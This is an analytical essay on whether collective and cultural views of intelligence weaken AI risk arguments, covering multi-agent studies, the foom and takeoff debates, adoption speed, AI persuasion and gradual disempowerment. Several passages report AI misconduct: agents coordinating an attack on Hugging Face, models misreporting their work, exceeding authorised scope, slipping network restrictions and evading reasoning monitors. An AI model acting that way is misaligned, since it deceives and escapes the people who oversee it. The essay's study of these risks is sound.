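Mixing models from several companies may become a less effective remedy as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

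Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who get a question wrong probably also tend to choose those. So the 60% figure doesn't show that models are more alike than people are. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

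Shared judgements can have practical effects even if the models never communicate. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some applicants are less suitable, so good employers would also agree to some extent. But when models share a mistake about an applicant, applying to more employers doesn't help her much.

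### When more agents help

A group's usefulness also depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. They gave the teams and the single agents matching budgets. The average effect of using a team was a relative change of −0.3%, but this average hides very different results:

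- In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for single agents, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could study the news while others read company filings or assessed operations.
- In a game that required planning how to craft objects, agents working separately succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for single agents, a relative loss of 70%. Each step depended on the one before, so there was little to divide.

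In the crafting game, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check materials that every agent could already see. Teams also tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. The researchers estimated that errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, and about fourfold when a coordinator checked them.

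These results came from 2025 models and teams of no more than four agents. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, found that larger groups can keep improving if they share information differently. In many earlier systems, every agent had to read what all the others wrote, so each had more to read as the group grew. Qi and colleagues built a shared store that works more like the web. An agent posts finished work and lists the earlier posts it used. Others can search the store, but each search returns only a limited number of posts. Posts that later work builds on rank higher.

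| Task, with the small model Qwen3.5-9B | One agent | Sixteen agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions from a large collection of web documents | 38.1% | 65.3% |
| Proving theorems in Lean | 24.0% | 56.0% |
| Finding planted contradictions in software manuals | 4.1% | 29.4% |

On a fourth task, fixing real software, the gains stopped after eight agents. In further tests, groups kept improving up to 128 agents. With the stronger model Claude Sonnet 5, eight agents found 57.5% of the contradictions in a harder version of that task, while one agent found 10.6%.

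The larger groups also used more computing power, so some of the gain came from doing more work. Agents that never communicated also did better in larger groups, though not as well as agents with the store. The researchers designed the contradiction task to reward combining information from many documents. Still, all the agents in a group ran on the same model with the same instructions, so copies can evidently contribute different things if they read different documents and build on one another's results.

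The store also deals with the problem from the paper-plane experiment, where people who saw more planes copied less selectively. An agent that searches the store gets a few highly ranked results, however many other agents write to it. The agent can use the ranking to choose what to copy, much as people use others' success to choose whom to copy.

Agents have also coordinated outside such experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unapproved shared message board to coordinate a several-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

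### Collectives in earlier writing on risk

Bostrom's 2014 book on AI risk described a collective form of superintelligence long before these experiments. The wiki entry *Collective superintelligence* gives his definition as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the chapter, adds that such a system is especially good at tasks that split into parts. Kim, Gu and colleagues found something similar in their tests.

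Today's companies fall short of this standard. *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. It also suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, though Einstein did. That is a guess, but it identifies a limit that the formula leaves out, since some problems may need one exceptional idea that no number of ordinary minds would find. AI groups could escape the limit on speed more easily than companies can.

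Eric Drexler (2019) argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many limited AI services working together than from one agent. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, thought it was reasonably likely that developers would train AGI among other agents. He argued that if the agents cooperated, it might be useful to think of the whole group as one AGI.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, develop this idea into what they call patchwork AGI, a network of agents that is generally intelligent even though no single agent in it is. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trends and a fourth combine the results. They expect cost to encourage this arrangement, because a cheap specialist is good enough for many jobs. General ability could build up gradually as agents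 gained skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduced a better way of assigning tasks.

Evans and colleagues expect such a network to include people, but people might have only a small role and might not direct it. Tomašev and colleagues describe a case in which the agents set the goals and hire people only for narrow expert or physical tasks. They would still call this patchwork AGI, though in a weaker sense.

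Tomašev and colleagues propose counting a network as patchwork AGI if it routinely solves problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. The groups that Qi and colleagues tested don't meet this standard. They did better than single agents on a few kinds of task, and one agent with more time might have solved some of the same problems. But they fit the more modest idea of a collective brain, because agents built on work they hadn't done themselves and the group achieved more as a result.

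## Do these accounts predict a slower or less concentrated rise in AI power?

Agents that build on one another's work could spread ability across many companies, or help one company get far ahead of the others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over a similar question. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. Their dispute bears on the risk argument's claims that AI could greatly exceed people, perhaps quickly (premise 2), and that more intelligence brings more power (premise 3).

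Hanson expected a gradual change, like the spread of farming or industry. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view that many people develop many technologies over decades by building on one another's inventions, as when gears led to the steam engine and then the railway. He thought a capable AI would need a great deal of knowledge and many particular skills, and that rival projects would share or sell much of this content. He praised Cyc, the attempt to write down common sense, because he thought lack of knowledge was the main reason AI systems learned slowly.

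Yudkowsky cared more about architecture, the design that determines how a system learns and reasons. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay that questions whether models can keep speeding up progress on their own, quotes a 2008 description of giving an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". Each improvement would make the AI better at finding the next one. A single project could then pull far ahead before its rivals could copy it.

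Language models have partly confirmed both men's views. They are capable largely because they contain an enormous amount of human knowledge, as Hanson expected, but they acquired it by training one general design on text rather than by combining thousands of hand-made parts. Several companies have built strong models because they all know that design and can use much of the same text. But training the best models costs so much that few companies can compete.

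Eric Drexler's *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* is closer to Hanson's view. Drexler thinks AI is already improving AI, through thousands of tools that each make some research task easier. He still expects this to lead to superintelligence, so a widely distributed process need not be slow or harmless.

### Can one system outdo a civilisation?

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet used a collective view of intelligence to argue against Yudkowsky's side. Apart from a no-free-lunch argument, his case rested mostly on the claim that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, tools and other people. He argued that a clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would achieve little, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. He wrote that civilisation would eventually build superhuman AI, but that such an AI could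 not design its successor alone, any more than a person could. If one part of the system improved, he argued, other parts would limit the gain.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He aimed only to refute Chollet's arguments, not to show that an explosion will happen. He argued that all people have nearly the same kind of brain, so the limits of human geniuses are weak evidence about the limits of minds with other designs. He added that Chollet's reasoning would also imply that no human could reach the Moon, because even the smartest chimpanzee could not build a rocket.

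Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero. Go players had accumulated their knowledge over many generations, and no individual could have invented it alone. The program overtook them in three days without using their games. So there is no general rule that one system can't go much further than a civilisation has. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should think AI research is different from Go.

Cultural accounts suggest that AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are a poor guide to how long a machine would take to do AI research. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games and learn the result of each immediately. A researcher testing whether a new training method works on large models may have to wait weeks and pay for a great deal of computing. These constraints don't prevent a machine from doing the research, but they can slow it down.

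Yudkowsky also cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with four chess masters leading them. Yudkowsky concludes that people combine their brainpower inefficiently because speech carries so little information between them. That may be true, but it was one game, and Kasparov had learned from the same chess tradition as his opponents. He outplayed a badly coordinated crowd, which is much easier than outdoing everything earlier players had discovered.

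Chollet's point about bottlenecks is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky imagined making AI researchers' brains run a thousand times faster and guessed that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because experiments would still take time. A standard formula from computing shows how much depends on such delays:

Speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Here s is the share of working time that goes to steps that don't get faster, and k is how many times faster everything else becomes. With k at 1,000, the results are:

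| Share of time that doesn't get faster | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | About 48 times |
| 10% | About 10 times |
| 50% | About 2 times |

If researchers kept working the same way, Yudkowsky's guess would require the slow steps to take up less than 2% of their time today. But he expected them to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. His disagreement with Chollet therefore depends partly on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models.

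Chollet added that science had made roughly linear progress for decades, even though scientists kept getting better tools. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this about recent history. He blamed bureaucracy, and pointed out that every new person has to learn from scratch because nobody can copy knowledge into a brain. But he disputed Chollet's wider claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially, citing the world economy as one that has. The economy's growth is good evidence that societies get past many bottlenecks, but it involved billions of people over centuries, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

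### The argument from chimpanzees

Yudkowsky repeatedly compares humans with chimpanzees in his reply. Their ancestors separated only a few million years ago. Human brains are about three times as large and seem to work in much the same way, yet humans have become vastly more powerful. If a modest change to a brain could produce such a large gain in power, a modest change to an AI might too. The industry's computing power grows several times over in a few years, so the jump could come with little warning.

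In an influential reply, *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version. That version would already transform the world, so the last step would be less of a shock. On this view, chimpanzees are a misleading example because evolution hadn't selected them for skill at technology, science or passing on knowledge, so a simple change could make an enormous difference to those abilities. AI developers, by contrast, constantly try to make their systems more useful, so they should find such changes early and improve them more steadily.

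This reply depends on two claims that Richard Ngo examined in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50% chance to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance to the claim that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement. He stressed that both figures were very rough.

His doubts about the first claim come from research on copying. If each learner has a 90% chance of correctly copying a skill from the previous person, the skill will reach an average of ten people, including the first, before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it will reach 20, and at 99% it will reach 100. Culture could therefore suddenly become much more useful to a species whose memory and social skills improve gradually. If so, explaining human power by culture doesn't rule out sudden jumps.

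On the second claim, Ngo pointed out that AI researchers have overlooked big ideas before. Many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. Researchers also don't design a network's inner workings directly, so they may not notice that an important ability is missing. If they find a good idea late, it could have a larger effect because they would have more computing power to use with it.

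Christiano's reply therefore weakens the analogy but doesn't refute it. It is also less reassuring than the word "slow" suggests, because even Christiano, as Ngo noted, expected much faster change than the mainstream does.

The timing of human history is stronger evidence for a cultural explanation. People had brains of about the modern size long before they had farms, and most of the growth in their power has come in the last few centuries. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems, including with technology. A better brain may have been necessary for techne to grow, but techne took a very long time to grow after that brain evolved. If AI followed the same path, a new design might make little difference until many systems had used it for years.

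### Starting with the library already full

AI probably won't repeat the slowest part of that history. Early humans had to discover nearly everything, but a language model can take in more text during months of training than a person could read in many lifetimes. A child also needs years to learn what her parents know, whereas a company can start another copy of a trained model with all the same knowledge almost immediately.

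A file copies almost perfectly, so a skill can survive in AI systems for as long as someone chooses to keep it. Henrich's theory implies that a population that passes on skills this reliably could accumulate knowledge unusually fast, provided it also kept trying new things.

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* uses the same history to argue against a sudden jump. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that training will produce an inner process that improves much faster than training can, as human culture outran evolution. Pope thinks human abilities shot up because most of what an animal learned used to die with it, until culture let people pass on much more. AI training already changes the model's knowledge directly, so a new process would have no comparable loss of learning to fix.

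His point about training is good, but it applies less to use, since an agent still loses much of what it discovers in a day's work unless its harness saves it. If developers found a reliable way to combine what millions of copies learn, they might remove a bottleneck similar to the one culture removed for humans. This could also happen gradually, since harnesses already let agents keep and share notes.

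Absorbing human culture does not by itself take a model far beyond that culture. From text, a model can learn what people have written down, but often not what an experienced technician knows about an unreliable machine. To go beyond what people already know, it needs new results. It can get them quickly in mathematics, where software can check a proof, but much more slowly in medicine, where a trial may last years. We should therefore expect some abilities to rise very fast while others lag.

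Copying also affects how concentrated power is. Most of the culture in training text is available to many developers, which helps rivals catch up. But what a company's agents learn while working for its customers may be available only to that company. If this private experience becomes more valuable than public text, the company with the most users could gain a lasting lead. Hanson's picture is more likely if employees, publications and rival products spread the lessons quickly.

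### Why an invention isn't yet a change in the world

Premise 3 requires capability to turn into power, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this will be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate inventing a technology from turning it into products and from getting people to use it. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same work, illustrates the stages with language models:

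1. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model.
2. Companies build products with it, such as a code editor.
3. Early users try new things, such as making simple apps for themselves.
4. People and organisations adapt, perhaps until highly personalised software is common.

Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity when they just replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor. They gained much more after they rearranged their factories around many small motors, but this took decades, and a more powerful motor wouldn't have done it for them.

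In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. They don't use "normal" to mean trivial or predictable. They expect the effects to come slowly even if capabilities advance rapidly, because many limits on a system's power lie outside it. They think even an AI that improved its own design couldn't remove those limits. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

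In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Henry Farrell gives a political reason for the delay. New technologies often require people to reorganise their work and institutions, and people fight over who will benefit. He borrows Cosma Shalizi's suggestion that the Industrial Revolution was the Singularity, the moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition, but prefers to say that we are still living through a "Slow Singularity". This idea describes the past well, but it also shows that a slow process can leave people with much less control over their lives.

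Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at two tasks that bear directly on power: forecasting events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that a large amount of calculation gives a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting, because a good team can already extract nearly everything useful from the available data, and better AI tools would help the team too.

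The reply depends on people having access to similar tools and time to use them. A government facing a new system might have neither. The predictions are still valuable because researchers can test them before the whole economy changes.

The general framework is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it, because it concerns what happens after a capability exists. They regard their central claim as so weak that many readers find it almost true by definition. Nearly everyone accepts that there are steps between invention and impact, but people disagree about how long those steps take when AI can do some of the work of building products and teaching people to use them. To improve the evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which measures AI agents, into an early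 warning system for important new abilities.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that the original essay has significant flaws and stresses how much superintelligent AI could change. Both views can be right about different systems. An AI office assistant has to fit into an office, whereas a system that could run its own laboratories and factories might avoid many of the organisations that slow adoption. Yudkowsky made this argument to Chollet, using the example of an AI that could design its own biological machinery. Nobody has built such a system, and building one would itself require laboratories, suppliers and time.

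### Evidence from 2026

If the slower view is right, gains should shrink as work moves from a model to a product and then to its users. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found this in software. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Even when AI helps write the code, people still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it.

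The two percentages aren't perfectly comparable, because the first is the largest effect and the second is for a different outcome. Some of the extra activity may also have been low-value code that nobody would have written by hand. And releases could catch up once companies reorganise, as factories eventually did. The study is good evidence of a bottleneck in 2026, but we can't infer from it how long the bottleneck will last.

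The faster view predicts instead that AI companies will use AI for more and more of the work of improving AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work. Anthropic measured this itself and used its own models to rate the work, so the figure warrants caution. Even so, a rise this large in six months would be surprising if research organisations adopted AI as slowly as air traffic control does.

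The gain in speed depends on how much work remains. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the company would finish its research about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would finish ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would therefore come near the end, if the last tasks can be automated. Both sides should expect a modest effect so far.

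A feedback loop also has to produce enough improvement to keep itself going. Suppose AI help makes the next model 10% better at research, which leads to a further 5% improvement, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain levels off at about 20%. If each round instead adds at least as much as the one before, improvement continues until something else limits it. Cunningham and colleagues judged that AI's feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining. The loops could become stronger as AI takes over more of the work.

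Forecasts of much faster progress often rely on growth in the number of workers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that each leading AI company's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, mostly AI. But copies of a model tend to have similar ideas, so progress won't grow in proportion to the number of workers.

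Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that researchers need ways to divide a project among many workers. In the past, these methods usually developed fast enough that shortages of researchers and equipment limited progress more. If AI suddenly supplies a huge number of researchers, coordination could become the main limit. Teams of agents are one attempt to raise that limit.

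The figures from software and from Anthropic are compatible. AI companies are probably among the easiest organisations to change, because they write software, can test much of it quickly, and employ people eager to use AI. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that models could improve quickly while courts, regulations and old computer systems delay their use elsewhere.

Several later observations could help to decide between the two views:

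| What to measure | Result that would favour slower, wider change | Result that would favour faster, more concentrated change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research in AI companies | AI does most of the work, but progress barely speeds up | Progress keeps speeding up without a matching increase in staff or computing power |
| The gap between companies | Rivals soon match each new model | The leader's advantage grows with every model |
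| Software | Releases and use stay far behind coding activity | Releases and use catch up within a few years |
| Forecasting and persuasion | Trained teams with simple tools keep up with AI | AI clearly beats those teams |
| Learning during work | Each new job needs its own data and training | What one agent learns soon helps every copy |

A rise in AI power doesn't have to be both fast and concentrated. Progress could speed up at every company at once, so that AI power grew quickly without concentrating in any one of them. Or one company could slowly build a lead that nobody else can afford to challenge.

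### Slow adoption and high capability

Slow adoption is weak evidence about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it whether or not capabilities continue to rise rapidly, so we can't use it to infer whether they will. Factories were slow to adopt electricity, but that didn't mean electric motors would remain weak. Similarly, a hospital might take ten years to approve an AI system that was capable of the job from the start.

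The delay also protects people less from a system that doesn't need their cooperation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* explains that Narayanan and Kapoor use the speed of adoption to argue that effects on jobs will be gradual, and make a separate argument about misuse. They are right to separate the two, because a company has to change its procedures before AI can take over its accounts department, but an agent can break into the company's computers without those changes. For example, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without needing the company to adopt them.

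## Do they weaken the case for AI risk or change it?

An agent that breaks into a company's computers may be doing something its makers never wanted, and the last two premises of the risk argument are about such conflicts. Premise 4 is that a capable system may have goals that conflict with human goals, and premise 5 is that people could therefore lose control. Neither premise is explicitly about a single mind, but Bostrom's example of a machine that calculates digits of pi depends on one. The machine can cooperate for years and then turn on its makers only if it keeps the same goal and can remember and hide its plan.

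Collective and situated accounts give reasons to doubt that AI systems will be so unified. An AI agent consists of a model, a harness and someone's instructions, and it has no memory of what it did yesterday unless the harness saved a record. A thousand copies would have to coordinate to carry out a secret plan. This makes Bostrom's example less typical, but it does little to weaken premise 4, which requires only something that pursues a goal, as a ship's crew or a company can. People can even lose control of something that has no goal. Nobody planned the 2008 financial crisis, and governments still struggled to contain it.

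If ability is spread over many systems, people have more places to intervene: the model, the harness or the rules about what an agent may access. But they can no longer solve the problem by switching off one machine, especially once hospitals and banks depend on the whole arrangement.

### The charge of distraction

Critics who see AI as a cultural or social technology often object that the fear of a superintelligent agent misdescribes the technology, because it treats a product that companies make from other people's writing as a creature with its own aims. They also object that this fear draws attention away from harms that can happen without such a creature. A few companies own the largest models, employers can use them to cut jobs or wages, and anyone can use them to produce false but believable text. This is why Hanna and Bender tell readers to ask what a warning about AGI hides. A company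 that warns of a future superintelligence sounds responsible, and the warning may lead politicians to discuss the company's next model instead of its market power.

The complaint about attention could be right even if the danger were real. It is strongest where people have to choose between the two concerns, as when a regulator with ten staff decides what to investigate first, and weaker where one investigation would serve both.

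The complaint about description has a more direct answer. To do serious harm, a system needs the capability to do it and access to the people or machines it would affect, but not a unified mind. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from many agents sharing a message board. Similarly, a program that finds security holes is dangerous on the internet and much less so on an isolated computer, whether or not it has beliefs.

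### AI against champion debaters

Persuasion is a good test of this answer because both sides worry about it as a source of power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a chatbot about something unrelated to politics.

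| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three came back to spend eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They became about one point more persuasive, a gain that could easily have been due to chance, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

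The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed, which left it tied with the coached debaters. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restrictions also reduced its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

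The AI seems to have beaten the debaters by putting far more information in front of the reader, rather than by thinking more deeply. One might expect this from what Gopnik calls a cultural technology. Someone can fully accept her description of language models and still conclude that they give their users, or their owners, an unusual amount of influence.

The AI's advantage extended to behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving part of a small bonus to a children's charity barely tests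 that, and the debaters had no AI tools during their conversations. But the results should still lower confidence in the prediction.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

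Participants had also agreed to a paid conversation, whereas a campaign has to get voters to read hundreds of words from a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reaching people may matter more than persuading them well. Companies with popular chatbots already reach hundreds of millions of people a week. Even if every campaign could use the same AI, those companies could decide which positions to promote through their chatbots.

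The study is therefore as relevant to concentrated ownership and misinformation as it is to superintelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that an AI system with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit it. At least for persuasion, people can worry about one of these dangers without neglecting the others.

### A model that didn't ask permission

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, is evidence about whether a system stays within the access people give it. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved more deceptively in testing than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra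 launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

Suppose a user asks an agent to finish a sales report, but some figures are in a folder the agent isn't supposed to open. One agent might give up too early, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". A better one would ask for permission. An agent with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults might get into the folder and leave this out of its summary. Astra had become less lazy, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits.

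This supports a modest version of premise 4. The model could come into conflict with the user without any secret aim, just by treating her restrictions as obstacles to the goal she had given it. Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals predicts this kind of conflict, but nothing in these reports suggests that the model wanted to gain power or protect itself. The evidence is also second-hand, since OpenAI ran the tests and journalists reported what it told them.

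Greater capability doesn't always make this problem worse. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and the trouble came with the update after Astra.

Premise 5 did not come true in this case, because OpenAI noticed the problem and held the model back. The company also paused some work on its most capable models after a separate incident. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a different model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later, which is enough time for an agent to do a great deal.

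Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI kept control in these cases with the help of tests and monitors, which become less useful if models learn to recognise or evade them.

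### Companies as artificial agents

OpenAI could withhold a model because a few people controlled it. Nobody controls a market in the same way, which is one reason writers have long compared AI with corporations and markets. In 2017, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technology executives who fear a machine that pursues one aim regardless of the damage are describing how their own companies behave.

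A company can count as an agent under Legg and Hutter's definition. It can keep pursuing profit after all its founders have left, and it can pollute a river even though none of its employees wants it polluted. So a system can have goals that conflict with people's interests even when it is made up of people.

Some people find this reassuring, because societies have long restrained companies with laws, taxes and unions. Others reply that these restraints often fail and that AI will make companies more powerful. But companies have always needed people, which complicates both arguments. Employees can refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike, and they also live with the harm their company does, such as a polluted river. A company run by AI agents could work much faster and would have far fewer people able to object.

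### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, build a risk argument on this dependence on people. They describe how humanity could permanently lose control even if AI improved gradually and no system ever tried to seize power. They use "alignment" for how well any system gives people what they want, including an economy or a state. Their argument has six steps:

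1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but not automatically.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
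5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people may eventually be unable to obtain resources or influence events, or even to survive.

In the United States, consumer spending equals about 70% of the economy and workers' pay about 60%. Shops sell what ordinary people want because those people have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Similarly, a government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and cooperative. It would have less reason to listen to them if its funding came mainly from taxes on AI profits.

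People might see this coming and still fail to stop it. A company that has humans check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Students have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, so employers find fewer skilled people and rely on AI even more. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of that money to influence laws and public opinion, which might otherwise have held the change back.

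People could even be better off in the early stages. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 60 of them. If the economy grows to 1,000 units and people's share falls to 10%, they receive 100. They are richer but have much less say in how the economy uses its resources, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities.

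The argument depends on AI being able to do nearly all human work cheaply. If adoption is slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people have more time to respond, but the delay wouldn't change what the process leads to.

A more serious objection is that people could keep control through ownership. If human shareholders own the AI companies and the AI systems obey them, those shareholders remain powerful. That would be terrible for everyone else, but it would concentrate human power rather than disempower humanity. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee, and that owners who insist on close oversight will lose to those who don't. This reply is convincing for routine decisions but less so for the largest ones, because a shareholder who can't follow a million daily purchases can still vote to close the company.

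Many governments that live on oil revenue give their citizens little say, which fits the argument that states respond to citizens because they need their work. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so that need is not the only thing that keeps a state responsive. Strong institutions may survive without it if people establish them early enough.

Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough, because every company could have an obedient AI and still face pressure to replace its staff. Their argument doesn't depend on premise 1. It also makes labour central to the catastrophe, a topic critics accuse the risk debate of ignoring.

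### Would people notice a change in culture?

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, considers culture the most dangerous part of gradual disempowerment because people may not notice the change. Someone who loses her job knows it, but if the AI systems she talks to change her values, she would judge the change by her new values. In memetic capture, AI systems increasingly take over how communities produce, select, pass on and argue about ideas, until culture no longer serves human flourishing and people can't recognise what has happened.

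Sahoo describes three ways this could happen. AI-made stories, music and images could crowd out human work because they are cheaper and more personal. Recommendation systems could decide which ideas spread. AI companions, tutors and therapists could replace the people who help others work out what they value, which Sahoo regards as the most profound of the three. In the past, ideas that badly harmed their followers tended to disappear when they damaged the communities that passed them on. This was always a weak safeguard, and it would be weaker if machines kept the ideas in circulation.

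Sahoo's example is Sydney, an unstable and manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Its conversations ended up in news articles and social media posts that were likely to become training data, and researchers could easily prompt other companies' models to behave like it. Sahoo concludes that the training loop, not people, spread this strain of culture. But users provoked the chatbot, journalists published the conversations and researchers wrote the prompts. The case shows that machine output can return to machines, but people played a large part in spreading it.

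The theory is also hard to test. If people don't complain about their culture, they may have been captured or they may like it. Print and television also changed what people wanted, and few would call every change a loss. To distinguish capture from ordinary cultural change, we need an idea of flourishing that doesn't depend on what people currently want, and people disagree about what flourishing is.

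Sahoo does propose something measurable, an index of human influence over culture:

Index = w₁P + w₂S + w₃R + w₄D

- P is the share of widely consumed works that people mainly created.
- S is the share of decisions about what to distribute that people made.
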